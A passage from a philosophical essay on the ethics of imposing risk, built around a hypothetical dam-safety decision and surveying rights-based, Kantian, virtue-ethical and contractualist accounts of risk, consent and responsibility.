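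Nozick considers whether people should pay everyone they expose to a risk, but measuring each risk and keeping the accounts would be enormously expensive. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which everybody may impose normal risks on everybody else and accepts the same risks in return. Nozick replies that a child who dies under this arrangement has had no comparable benefit from it. Fried's arrangement also fits the valley badly, because the residents expose the dam authority to far less danger than it exposes them to.

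Alternatively, people could pay only those they harm. This is much easier to run but seems useless to the dead. Nozick answers that people can sell their claims while they are alive. Suppose the authority promises $5 million to the estate of every resident the repaired system kills. At a 1 percent risk, a resident could sell that claim today for up to $50,000 and spend the money.

The authority would then need to be able to pay. The great flood kills everybody at once, so the authority would owe $50 billion on a single day. Nozick is uneasy about forbidding people to act because they couldn't cover the damage, since they may never cause any. But he also asks why others should bear the losses that result from their freedom. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends a stricter rule for harms that people can repair but not fully compensate. Under this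 rule, it is wrong to risk more of such harm than anybody could realistically repair. An authority might rebuild a flooded town, but it could not repair the harm of 10,000 deaths.

### Limits, and how risks add up

The other solution is to permit only risks below a threshold probability. *Risk Ethics* observes that most people would condemn a driver with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian and accept one with a 1 in a billion chance, so there must be a limit in between. But nobody has found a credible way to derive that limit, and it seems odd to set one without considering what good the risky activity does.

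Nozick considers basing the probability limit on expected harm, so that graver harms have lower limits. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a right. If a death is as bad as losing $5 million, then a 1 in 500 million chance of death is as bad as losing one cent, and a limit that low would forbid most of what a ban on all risk would forbid.

A fixed limit also gives inconsistent advice about combinations of acts. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006 for absolutists, who think that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may be innocent. Suppose an absolutist lets you shoot as long as the probability that he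 is innocent is no more than 5 percent. Now there are two skiers on two slopes, each threatening ten different people, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first, and you may shoot the second. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784

or 7.84 percent, so you may not shoot both.

The dam authority would face the same problem if it wanted to raise the water level and cut the night staff, and each change had an independent 4 percent chance of flooding the valley. A 5 percent limit would allow either change alone but not both, because together they would have a nearly 8 percent chance of causing a flood.

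One reply is to apply the limit to plans instead of single acts. The plan to do both carries 7.84 percent, so the authority must choose one. This works for two changes on the same day, but it is hard to say where a plan ends. Someone who makes 40,000 car journeys in her life, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody, has about a 0.4 percent chance of killing someone. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow any one of the journeys but forbid her from planning to make them all. It is also unclear whether past risks should count. If the authority raises the water in March and nothing happens, the staff cuts in June carry only 4 percent. If only future risks count, the authority can impose any total risk by deciding on one change at a time. If past risks count too, officials who inherit the dams from reckless predecessors may be unable to do anything.

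Limits per person also have the awkward result that someone can comply with them by spreading a danger over more people. In an example from McCarthy, a man can dump a chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of poisoning his one neighbour, or in a river, with a 1 in a million chance of poisoning each of a million people downstream. If the limit lies between those two figures, dumping in the pond violates the neighbour's right, but dumping in the river violates no one's, even though it has about a 63 percent chance of poisoning at least one person if the risks are independent.

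McCarthy himself gives up the threshold. According to Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, he and Michael Zimmerman hold that we have rights against risks of any size, and that the strength of such a right is the size of the harm discounted by its probability. This removes the sudden jump at the threshold. Two 4 percent risks are roughly twice as serious as one, and a million weak claims against the river outweigh a single stronger claim against the pond. Making toast is permissible because the neighbour's claim against it is extremely weak.

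Smith reports the complaint that this proposal devalues rights. If my wish for toast instead of bread can outweigh somebody's right, it is hard to see why we should call it a right. An absolutist can't accept the proposal, because it treats killing the innocent as a large but finite harm that can be discounted. If she treats it as infinitely bad instead, any chance of it is also infinitely bad, and she is again forbidden to do almost anything.

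For everyone else, the proposal looks very much like expected value. It can still differ by giving extra weight, as many rights theorists do, to harms people cause over harms they fail to prevent. Repair causes 100 expected deaths and prevents 180, so it is worse than Never if a death the authority causes counts for more than 1.8 times as much as one it fails to prevent. A weighting of two to one doesn't seem extreme, so someone who accepts it could reasonably oppose Repair even if she trusts the 1 percent estimate. Release causes 3,750 expected deaths to prevent 200, and fails on any such weighting.

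### Dangers that would need no explanation

Smith thinks the trouble comes from measuring risk only by probability. Suppose A picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in it, and fires it once at B. Each revolver has six chambers, so B's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000. This is below a limit of, say, 1 in 500,000, but A still seems to violate B's rights, and a bystander could use force to stop him.

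McCarthy's explanation, taken from Judith Jarvis Thomson, is that A intends to put B at risk, whereas someone making toast doesn't. Smith answers with two variations on the case. In one, A's toaster is broken, and a third party offers him a slice of toast if he plays the game with B. A wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better than in the original game. In the other, A doesn't want toast and uses the toaster only because it puts B in slight danger. This shows that A is a nasty person, but nobody could justly break his fingers to stop him.

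Nozick suspected that any line drawn along the scale of probability would look arbitrary. He suggested starting from other considerations, "perpendicular" to probability, which might forbid one act while permitting another with a greater expected harm, but he knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind. Smith attempts one by asking how much special explanation the harm would need if it happened. The bullet has to be in some chamber, and if it were in the one that A fired, there would be nothing further to explain, just as no winning set of lottery numbers needs more explanation than another. If A's toaster killed B, we would want to know about the faulty wiring, what was lying next to the toaster, and why A didn't raise the alarm.

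Smith ranks possible courses of events by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. The abnormality of a harm is the number of ranks between the most normal cases in which someone does the act and the most normal cases in which the act causes the harm. In the revolver game the abnormality is zero, however many revolvers there are. Smith calls risk measured this way "normic", and says each of us has a right that others not do things that could harm us in too normal a way.

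Normic risks don't add up across people. If there is a fairly normal course of events in which somebody downstream falls ill, then a particular person falls ill in it, and her own risk is as high as the risk that anybody does. But suppose a high fence and laws against trespass keep people away from the river, yet so many live nearby that the chance of poisoning at least one of them is still over 60 percent. Anyone who fell ill would have had to climb the fence, which would need explaining, so dumping the chemical in the river may violate no rights, while dumping it in the pond does. Smith accepts this implication of the proposal, though many people will find it hard to believe.

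The same worry applies to Release. Each of the three steps in the toy simulation, from the unfamiliar storm to the operators' failure to take over, seems to call for an explanation. A defender of Release might therefore argue, wrongly, that the flood would be abnormal and that nobody has a right against it, even at 70 percent. Smith mentions that we can avoid this conclusion by also accepting a right against high probabilities of harm. The combined view handles Release, but it again needs a numerical limit, with the problems that limits bring.

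The view is more useful for Repair. Suppose the remaining 1 percent consists of cases in which unlikely breakdowns happen together. The residents are then in roughly the position of the toast-maker's neighbour. Suppose instead that the engineers know of a flaw they couldn't remove, which opens the wrong gate at random in 1 percent of decades. Switching the system on is then more like firing a revolver with 100 chambers at the valley. The officials can't distinguish these possibilities by counting the runs that ended badly, but they could by reading the records of those runs.

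### A risk that comes to nothing

Suppose the officials choose Release, nobody in the valley ever hears of the forecast, and ten years pass without a flood. Philosophers call this a pure risk, meaning a risk that never results in the harm. If the officials wronged the residents, it is not obvious what the wrong was.

Claire Finkelstein argues that exposure to an unwanted risk is itself a harm. She reasons that we prefer not to face a chance of harm and have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who exposes us to one makes us worse off. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, defends her view with a case like one of her own. An airline flies a full aircraft with a technical defect that could make an engine fail in bad conditions. He thinks it makes sense to say that the passengers are already worse off because they are more likely to die.

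John Oberdiek argues that a risk can damage people's autonomy. To run her own life, a person needs enough acceptable options, and a risk can take options away even if she doesn't know about it. For example, a hidden trap on a path makes it unsafe to walk there. In the dam case, staying in the valley would likewise be unsafe.

Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, rejects both accounts, and his objection depends on what kind of probability the risk is. He illustrates evidential probability with a case where Beth aims a revolver at Adam. She believes she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. On her evidence, there is a 1 in 6 chance that she will kill him. But this chance exists only in her mind, and a degree of belief can't set back anybody's interests in the way that a trap does.

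Rowe asks when a risk, understood as an objective chance, would begin to do harm. He imagines a bingo machine with 20 balls that fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. There is no risk before Beth starts the machine, or after a ball has come out and the matter is settled, so the risk could only harm Adam while the balls are tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor knows all the causes at work and can see that 13 won't come out. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine, though she should be willing to pay if the risk itself were harming him. If the dam system's software is deterministic, a predictor who also knew the coming weather could likewise have foreseen the ten dry years.

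Steigleder also argues, against Oberdiek, that the loss of options seems to matter mainly because of the danger. Workmen who dig up a pavement reduce the options of everyone who walks there, but nobody complains as long as there are barriers and a safe way round, whereas we object to traps because they might hurt us.

Other critics broadly agree with Rowe. In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2021) argues that risk is harmful either never or only in a few cases, and that either way harmfulness can't be what makes it morally significant. In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) allows that a risk can do harm through its effects, such as distress, but thinks this covers too few cases to explain why pure risks are wrong in general. If the forecast leaked and people in the valley stopped sleeping, they would have a real injury to complain of, though Nozick wonders in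 a footnote whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquillisers instead of compensation. But keeping the forecast secret prevented that distress, so the distress can't explain why the secrecy was wrong.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a risk of harm is itself a harm. Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies to Rowe that an objective risk can be a harm, given the right understanding of objective probability. His example is a woman who has an undetected heart condition that severe stress would make fatal, but who happens to live her whole life without such stress. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the idea that a risk can harm people because they don't want it.

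| View | Did Release harm the residents if no flood came? | What they can complain of |
|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein | Yes, all 10,000 of them | Ten years at a chance of death they would have preferred to avoid |
| Oberdiek | Yes, though not materially | Living in the valley was not a safe option |
| Rowe | No | The officials may still have wronged them |

The answer matters in practice because many people think a wronged person is due compensation only if she was also harmed. On that principle, the authority may owe something to 10,000 people after ten dry years if Finkelstein is right, but may owe them nothing if Rowe is right. Rowe adds that imposing a risk is less seriously wrong because it is not a harm.

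On the evidence-relative view, Release was wrong even if no flood came, and we can say this without settling the debate about harm. Steigleder describes two people who find a pistol on a table. One points it at the other as a joke and pulls the trigger, but the magazine is empty. The joke was wrong even though there was never any danger. Similarly, even if the true chance of a flood was zero, the officials treated 10,000 lives as something they could gamble with for a small gain.

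### Kant on maxims and persons

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) wrote very little about risk, but he raised one case that resembles Repair. In his day, smallpox inoculation killed some of the people who chose it. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that someone who chooses inoculation risks his life to preserve it, and is in a more doubtful position than a sailor in a storm, because the sailor didn't cause the storm. He asks whether inoculation is permitted, and leaves the question open.

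Kant's general theory gives two tests. The first is that a person may act only on a maxim that she could also will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle she acts on, including her purpose. Borrowing money on a false promise fails this test, because if everybody did it, nobody would believe such promises and the borrower could never get the loan.

The maxim behind Release might be "To save lives sooner, I will switch on protective systems without making them safe first." If the authorities in 100 valleys acted on it at the same odds, about 37 or 38 valleys would be destroyed, which nobody trying to save lives could want. Careful driving passes the test, because drivers want to get about and can still do so if everyone drives carefully.

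This test seems to give the right answers, but its result depends on how people describe what they are doing. An official might say that her maxim was to follow the approval procedure. The test also adds less than one might expect when the purpose is to save lives. If the risk in each of the 100 valleys were 1.9 percent, the floods would kill about 19,000 people and the systems would save 20,000. An official who cared only about the number of lives could will that everyone take this gamble, and her limit on the risk would be 2 percent, the same as under expected value, so a Kantian who objects to the gamble needs another reason.

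Kant's second test forbids treating people merely as means. A company that released the system to learn from its failures would be using the residents as test subjects. The officials who choose Release are not doing this, since they gain nothing from the flood. Steigleder takes from Kant the broader idea that every person has an absolute value, or dignity, which limits what others may do to her and sometimes requires them to help her. He also draws on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who proposed that innocent people have an absolute right not to be "the intended victims of a homicidal project". This right doesn't cover Release either, because nobody intends the flood.

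Steigleder therefore proposes two principles, based on rights that are strong but not absolute. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason. Everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. The second principle is meant to prevent paralysis, because a ban on all risk would violate the rights of the people who had to obey it. A general ban on some risks would restrict people's freedom too much, but anyone who imposes a risk must have a sufficient reason if generally permitting it would leave others too exposed.

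The great flood surely belongs with the risks that need a reason. A driver can say that she could hardly live her own life without a car. A dam authority has no such personal reason, so its reason has to come from what the system does for the residents. Saving 20 more of them isn't a sufficient reason for a 37.5 percent chance of killing them all. Whether saving 180 is a sufficient reason for a 1 percent chance is harder to say, and Steigleder doesn't expect risk ethics to give precise answers to every such question. Respect seems to require that the officials could defend the risk as something they did for the people who face it.

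Respect may also explain why the size of a risk matters even after someone has been killed. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse, other things being equal, when the act was more likely to kill an innocent, because it shows greater disrespect for the victim and does more to undermine his security.

### When people agree to a risk

A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to the operation, and a guide may take a willing climber up a dangerous route. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, distinguishes risks that we may impose on someone only if she consents from risks that we may impose without asking. The risk from making toast is of the second kind. A 37.5 percent chance of death requires consent if any risk does.

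Consent matters only if the person knows what she is agreeing to and can refuse. A resident who agreed to Release without seeing the simulation would not have consented to the danger it revealed. Staying in her house after the authority puts up a notice is not consent either. The Stockholm project cites Thomson's view that taking a risk is not the same as consenting to the harm. Someone who leaves her bicycle unlocked has not agreed that a thief may take it. Some philosophers still think that people who knowingly run a risk have a weaker claim if the harm happens. This seems harsh on residents whose only alternative was to leave their homes.

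The larger difficulty is that a dam can't protect only the people who want it to. If every resident has a veto, any one of them can stop the system for everybody. If each has an independent 99.9 percent chance of agreeing to Repair, the chance that all 10,000 agree is about 1 in 22,000. Some residents are children, who can't consent for themselves. A resident who blocks Repair also leaves 180 of her neighbours to drown, whereas a patient who refuses an operation risks only her own life.

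Even unanimous consent might not satisfy Kant. He thought we have duties to ourselves, including a duty not to throw our lives away. If all the residents were adults and agreed to Release to get a slightly better flood service, they would have little reason to complain that the officials had wronged them. But Kant could still say they ought not to have agreed and the officials ought not to have asked. Modern Kantians who put more weight on people's own choices may disagree.

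### What someone's handling of a forecast shows

Virtue ethicists judge the official as well as her choice. The most relevant virtue is practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and respond to it well. An official who has it would want to know what the model left out, who had checked it, and whether the engineers believed the 70 percent. She would also notice if she was looking for flaws in the study only because she disliked its conclusion.

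W. K. Clifford's "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs. He reminds himself that she has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and dismisses his suspicions about the builders, until he sincerely believes she is safe. Clifford condemns him for reaching this belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. An official who talks herself out of believing a forecast does the same thing, and is not excused because she ends up sincerely believing that it is wrong.

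Courage also matters. In Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a courageous person fears the right things to the right degree, while a coward fears too much and a rash person too little. Aristotle says that someone who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or waves, would be a sort of madman. He adds that people can look brave without being so because they don't know about a danger, or because they have often won before and are confident. Many officials who have never had a flood look brave for these reasons.

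Choosing Release is not courageous, because the life being risked is mainly someone else's: the danger falls on the residents. Announcing the delay might take courage, because it means facing the families of the 20 people who drown during it. Caution can also be a vice, as when an official never approves any system because she is afraid of blame, and leaves 200 people to drown to protect her career.

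The usual objection to virtue ethics is that it doesn't tell us what to do when sensible people disagree. On Rosalind Hursthouse's account, an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. No such person seems likely to choose Release. But suppose one experienced official favours Repair because she can't accept 180 preventable deaths, and another favours Never because she thinks nobody should risk a whole community. Neither is rash or cowardly, and neither has ignored the evidence.

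A virtue ethicist can fairly reply that the other theories have the same problem. People who agree to maximise expected value still disagree about whether the risk under Repair is 1 percent or 3 percent, and rights theorists disagree about how much more it matters to cause a death than to let one happen. But people who disagree about the risk know what kind of evidence would settle it, while the two officials may have no further evidence to look for. Hursthouse accepts that in some dilemmas two virtuous people can do different things and both act well. That may be true when each can decide for herself, but the officials have to choose a single policy for the valley.

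## Whether the risk can be justified to each person exposed

The officials' single policy will affect 10,000 people, so they might ask what each person could say against it. T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, made this question the basis of a moral theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his version of contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it could reasonably be rejected by somebody.

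*Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* (Curran) explains that, on Scanlon's view, someone can object to a principle only because of what it does to her, not because it lowers total welfare. We must also compare these objections, or "complaints", one at a time instead of adding them up. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering agonising electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we could add up the viewers' complaints, a large enough audience would outweigh Jones. But no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so we must interrupt the match.

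When officials have only a forecast, the strength of a person's complaint depends on when she makes it. Before the officials choose Repair, a resident can complain of a 1 percent chance of dying in the great flood. If the flood comes, she can complain that it is killing her. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) presents this as a dilemma. If people can object to actual outcomes, the risks that most public policies create become hard to justify. If they can object only to expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis.

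James, Rahul Kumar and Johann Frick prefer expected outcomes. They are called ex ante contractualists because they compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post contractualists, including Sophia Reibetanz, instead ask what one could say to the people who end up harmed.

### Judging the valley by prospects

Under Release, each resident gains a 2 percent chance of being saved from an ordinary flood but has a 37.5 percent chance of dying in the great one. Each would be much safer under either of the other options, so every resident can reasonably object to Release. Repair gives each resident the best chance of survival, 0.8 percentage points better than Never, so on the ex ante view nobody can reasonably object to it.

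This verdict doesn't require adding up risks across people, but it would change if the dangers were unequal. Suppose 500 residents live on a hillside that the great flood would reach but ordinary floods never do. Repair gives them a 1 percent chance of death and nothing in return. The 180 people it saves all come from the other 9,500, for each of whom it lowers the risk of death by about 1.9 percentage points and raises it by 1, a net reduction of 0.9. The hillside residents now have the strongest complaint, so the officials must choose Never, although Repair would still save 80 more lives on average. Few people would accept that a difference of a tenth of a percentage point should decide the choice.

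The ex ante view can also seem too permissive. If the authorities picked a few people at random for fatal medical experiments, and the results saved millions, everyone's prospects might improve. James replies that each person also has an interest in controlling her own body, and that the issue is how much this interest weighs against saving lives. The reply helps, but it means contractualists can't judge a policy by survival chances alone.

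### Known victims and unknown ones

On the ex ante view, it matters whether we know who the victims will be. Steuwer examines this with a series of cases, three of them from Michael Otsuka. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States. If it is stopped one way, Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, would lose his leg. The other way would spare Bob but expose each of 40 million Californians to a 1 in 40 million chance of dying.

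The expected number of Californian deaths is one in every case, but the risk takes different forms.

- In Dust, exactly one Californian will die, because of a genetic predisposition that nobody can trace in time.
- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel picks the victim at random.
- In Guns, 40 million guns each have an independent 1 in 40 million chance of firing, so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies and a 26 percent chance that at least two do.
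- In Gas, which Steuwer adds, there is a 1 in 40 million chance that everybody in California dies, and otherwise nobody does.

According to Steuwer, Frick thinks it matters whether we can identify the victim (*Contractualism and social risk*, 2015). If identifying them is impossible or too burdensome, we should treat the case as one where many people each face a tiny risk. Bob's complaint about his leg is then stronger than anyone else's, even in Dust.

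Steuwer disagrees about Dust. He argues that the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die, so she has a complaint against certain death whether or not anyone knows who she is. He compares this case to that of a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases, without knowing which patient has which. The doctor would be deceiving herself if she thought that any treatment gave both patients the same prospects, because she knows that what helps one will harm the other.

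Steuwer sides with Bob in Wheel because there is no such person before the wheel stops. Ex post contractualists do not, because they think the eventual victim has a complaint whoever she turns out to be.

| Case | Frick's view | Steuwer's view | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Spare Bob's leg | Spare California | Spare California |
| Wheel | Spare Bob's leg | Spare Bob's leg | Spare California |
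| Guns | Spare Bob's leg | Spare Bob's leg | Probably spare California |
| Gas | Spare Bob's leg | Spare Bob's leg | Spare Bob's leg |

The last column assumes that ex post contractualists discount each complaint by the chance that the harm won't happen, and they have good reason to. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a flight path that would shorten many journeys but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the one inhabitant of a remote island. Without the discount, his complaint would count as much as a complaint against certain death, and flying over him would never be permissible.

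Reibetanz limits full-strength complaints to cases where someone is certain to be harmed, but Steuwer objects that this puts too much weight on certainty. On Reibetanz's view, a tiny chance that the roulette wheel would jam and kill nobody would make Wheel permissible, which is hard to believe.

With discounting, however, ex post contractualists have to treat Gas differently from Wheel, although both have one expected death. In Gas, even the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists are also biased against unknown victims, which is the charge they usually make against the ex ante view.

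### Twenty near-certain deaths against a shared risk

The great flood is like Gas, because either everybody dies in it or nobody does. Ordinary floods are more like Wheel. If the officials choose Repair, about 20 people will almost certainly drown during the year of delay, although nobody knows who they will be.

An ex post contractualist holds that each of these 20 people has a nearly full-strength complaint. Their chance of dying is 37.5 percent under Release and close to 100 percent under Repair, a difference of about 62.5 percentage points. For each of the other 9,980 residents, Release raises the risk from the great flood by 36.5 points, from 1 percent to 37.5 percent. If the officials must defer to the strongest single complaint, they must choose Release.

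This awful result depends on all the residents facing the same flood. Suppose instead that each resident had an independent 37.5 percent chance of being killed by the system, or 1 percent after repairs. Release would then almost certainly kill about 3,750 people and Repair about 120, including those who die during the delay. Even an ex post contractualist who compared complaints one at a time would choose Repair.

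The ex ante view can go wrong in the same way if the victims of the delay are known. Suppose next year's floods will certainly drown the 20 residents of one street, and nobody can move them. They now have the strongest complaint on that view as well, and it favours Release. (At the uncorrected estimate of 70 percent, their complaint would shrink to 30 points and everyone else's would grow to 69, so both views would favour Repair.)

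The best solution is to add some complaints together. Curran describes a test, based on the work of Alex Voorhoeve, under which a weaker complaint counts against a stronger one only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the lesser harm to spare someone else the greater one. Nobody may let Jones suffer to avoid missing fifteen minutes of football, so the viewers' complaints don't count against his. But surely nobody has to accept a 36.5 percent chance of death to spare a stranger a 62.5 percent chance. The complaints of the 9,980 therefore count together against those of the 20 and easily outweigh them.

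| How the officials decide | Best option if the risk from the system is shared | Best option if each resident's risk is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, with unknown victims | Repair | Repair |
| Ex post, one complaint at a time | Release | Repair |
| Ex post, adding comparable complaints | Repair | Repair |

Contractualists who allow this must say which complaints are comparable, and that may be as hard as finding a threshold for rights against risk. But if they don't allow it, they can't explain why Release is wrong in the versions of the case where 20 people are nearly certain to die.

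### An answer to the people who drown

Suppose the officials choose Repair and the great flood comes anyway. An ex ante contractualist can point out that Repair gave every resident the best chance of survival. This is a good defence of the decision, but the residents may think they are owed more than that. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't adequately explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation.

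In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with. This seems closer to what a resident cares about, since she has reason to want good prospects and also to object if she is the one who dies. The compromise still needs a way to weigh these reasons when they conflict, as they do when the policy that gives everyone the lowest risk is certain to kill someone.

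### What people in the far future can demand

Contractualists can ask what complaints future people would have. Curran argues that even if future people count as much as living ones, their claims to protection from catastrophe are usually very weak.

In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will save ten patients who would otherwise certainly die, or fund research on AI security in a country of 100 million people. The country faces a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in it, and his donation would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment, but it would improve each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million.

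On the ex ante view, each patient's complaint is much stronger than that of anyone in the larger group. Adding up comparable complaints doesn't change this, because Curran thinks such a small risk isn't comparable to near-certain death. Similarly, a bystander must cross the road to help a choking child, even though a car might hit them. The test is less convincing when a whole population faces the risk. If 100 million people each ran an independent 1 in 2 million risk of death to save the ten patients, about 50 of them would die, so the case seems less like crossing the road to help a child.

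Curran accepts that ex post contractualists could favour the research if the risks were independent, because Arthur could then expect to save about 50 people. But the catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so the donation will almost certainly make no difference to anybody's survival. Arthur can tell the patients only that he let them die to slightly improve the odds for 100 million people, not that he did so to save 50 others.

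Curran argues that the complaints are weak because the donation changes the probability of catastrophe so little, not because the catastrophe is unlikely. On her view, even a likely catastrophe in the distant future gives the people living then only weak claims on us if we can do almost nothing about it. She allows exceptions where we can be fairly confident of helping, such as leaving money in trust for future people, and accepts that claims might be stronger if future people would otherwise be very badly off.

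The argument has an uncomfortable consequence, which Curran illustrates with a city of 10 million people below a volcano that has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can remove the danger or save one patient, Donald, but not both. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet a contractualist who compares complaints one at a time apparently must save Donald.

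Curran first replies that the government could justify a whole programme of disaster protection, since enough projects together will almost certainly save someone, even though each will probably save nobody. This reply has limits too, because a programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, yet a complaint against death discounted by 30 percent is still weaker than Donald's. Contractualists could solve this by adding up comparable complaints, but a useless project could still be justified as part of a successful programme.

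Her other reply is that some precautions reliably work once a disaster happens. An earthquake-resistant building may stand for decades without saving anyone, but it becomes more likely to save somebody as time passes. She thinks most efforts to prevent catastrophe in the far future are different, because we can't be confident that they work at all.

Some readers will think the volcano example shows that contractualism is wrong, and Curran takes this possibility seriously. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory both protects an individual from being outweighed by trivial harms to others and lets us protect large populations from unlikely disasters.

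### Extinction and the people who would never live

Curran sets aside the question of how our choices affect who exists. A discussion of extinction has to address it, because extinction would prevent future people from being born. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can object to extinction on behalf of existing people who would die early or suffer, but not on behalf of people who would never live.

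Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, examine her reasons. She argues that wronging someone involves ignoring their interests, and that a principle doesn't burden people by leaving them uncreated, because they never exist to bear the burden. She adds that existence isn't itself an interest, since people must exist before they can have interests.

One reply treats never existing as equivalent to a life that is neither good nor bad, so that someone who could have had a happy life is worse off without it. This would give every person we fail to create a strong complaint. Nearly everything we do affects who will be born, so nearly every principle would face such complaints, and we would be unable to act.

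Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an argument based on Derek Parfit's last work. Parfit thought that coming into existence could be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. If so, when we prevent a happy life, we fail to do something that would have been good for the person who would have lived it. Beard and Kaczmarek think this can give her a claim on us, because people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They don't think her claim must be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit, which might help them avoid the paralysis that the other reply risks.

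Their argument shows that contractualists needn't reject such claims from the outset, but the claims may add little in practice. If a single choice barely changes humanity's chance of survival, contractualists must discount each possible person's claim just as heavily as the claims in Arthur's case, and they can't make up for this by adding trillions of claims together.

Frick explains the wrongness of extinction differently, by appealing to what it would mean for humanity as a whole. This explanation goes beyond Scanlon's test, which allows only individuals' complaints.

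### When the people alive now are in danger

If a reckless choice endangers people who are alive now, contractualists can condemn it without settling these disputes. A system with a 37.5 percent chance of killing everybody on Earth would give each living person a strong complaint, even if nobody would otherwise have had children. The strength of the complaint depends on how much the choice changes that person's chance of survival. Someone deciding whether to release the system may change it greatly, while a donor to safety research may barely change it. Arthur's example shows that being alive now doesn't make a small claim strong.

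The difficulty returns once precautions have made the danger small. In the earlier example, a system's failure would kill all 8 billion people. Once the risk of failure is down to 0.1 percent, another year of repairs would cut it to 0.01 percent, but 20 valley residents would drown in ordinary floods during that year. The repairs would lower everyone's risk of dying from a failure by 0.09 percentage points. Each valley resident would also face a 0.2 percent chance of drowning during the delay, so her overall risk would rise by 0.11 points.

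An ex ante contractualist who compared complaints one at a time would have to stop the repairs, because the valley residents' complaint (0.11 points) is slightly stronger than anyone else's (0.09 points). Yet another year of repairs would save 7.2 million lives in expectation. If contractualists can add up comparable complaints, they can continue the repairs, because 0.09 and 0.11 are surely close enough. After that year, cutting the risk from 0.01 percent to 0.001 percent would give each person outside the valley only 0.009 points, against a loss of about 0.19 for each valley resident. This would still save 720,000 lives in expectation, but a contractualist could support it only if a complaint can count against one about 20 times as strong.

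## Who must act on the forecast, and what forecasters owe

A policy that can be justified to everyone still needs someone to carry it out. So far "the officials" have stood for everyone in charge of the dams, but in a real valley several parties would share the work. An operator would run the dams and switch the system on, its engineers would prepare the system, a regulator would license it, and the residents would live with the result. Suppose also that a passer-by finds a copy of the simulation report on a train and reads it. All of them could do something about the danger, but it would be odd if they all had the same duty.

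### Grounds for a duty

The operator has the clearest duty because it would create the risk. It must not choose Release, even if others could stop it. If the regulator issues a licence by mistake, the operator still has the same reason not to endanger the valley.

Profiting from a risk is a weaker ground for a duty to act, and it mostly affects who should pay. If the system saves the operator $5 million a year in wages, the operator can hardly ask the residents to pay for the repairs.

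People can also have duties because of their office or profession. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist quote the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, which requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The philosopher Michael Davis thinks such a code binds engineers because joining the profession means accepting an implicit contract with its other members. On another view, the code only records duties that engineers have anyway. For a well-established technology, engineers can build to an official safety standard and leave others to decide which risks are acceptable. A radically new technology has no such standard, so its engineers share responsibility for that decision. The dam system is new in this sense, so its engineers can't defend it just by saying they met the specification.

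The ability to prevent harm is another ground for responsibility, and it explains most of the regulator's duties. In 1997, Sweden adopted a road safety policy called Vision Zero, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries. Drivers remain responsible for how they drive, but the policy makes the designers of the system, such as road managers and car makers, ultimately responsible for safety. These designers have the resources to make roads safer, whether or not they caused a particular crash.

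Knowledge is mainly a condition for the other duties, as it is for blame. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's worry that nobody can foresee exactly how new technology will go wrong. Since we know from experience to expect surprises, we may have a duty to take precautions even against dangers we can't name. Someone who knows about the danger but has no power over the dams has a smaller duty to tell someone who does.

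| Who | Main grounds | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Would create the risk, profits from it, can stop it | Keep the system off until it is safe enough, and pay for the repairs |
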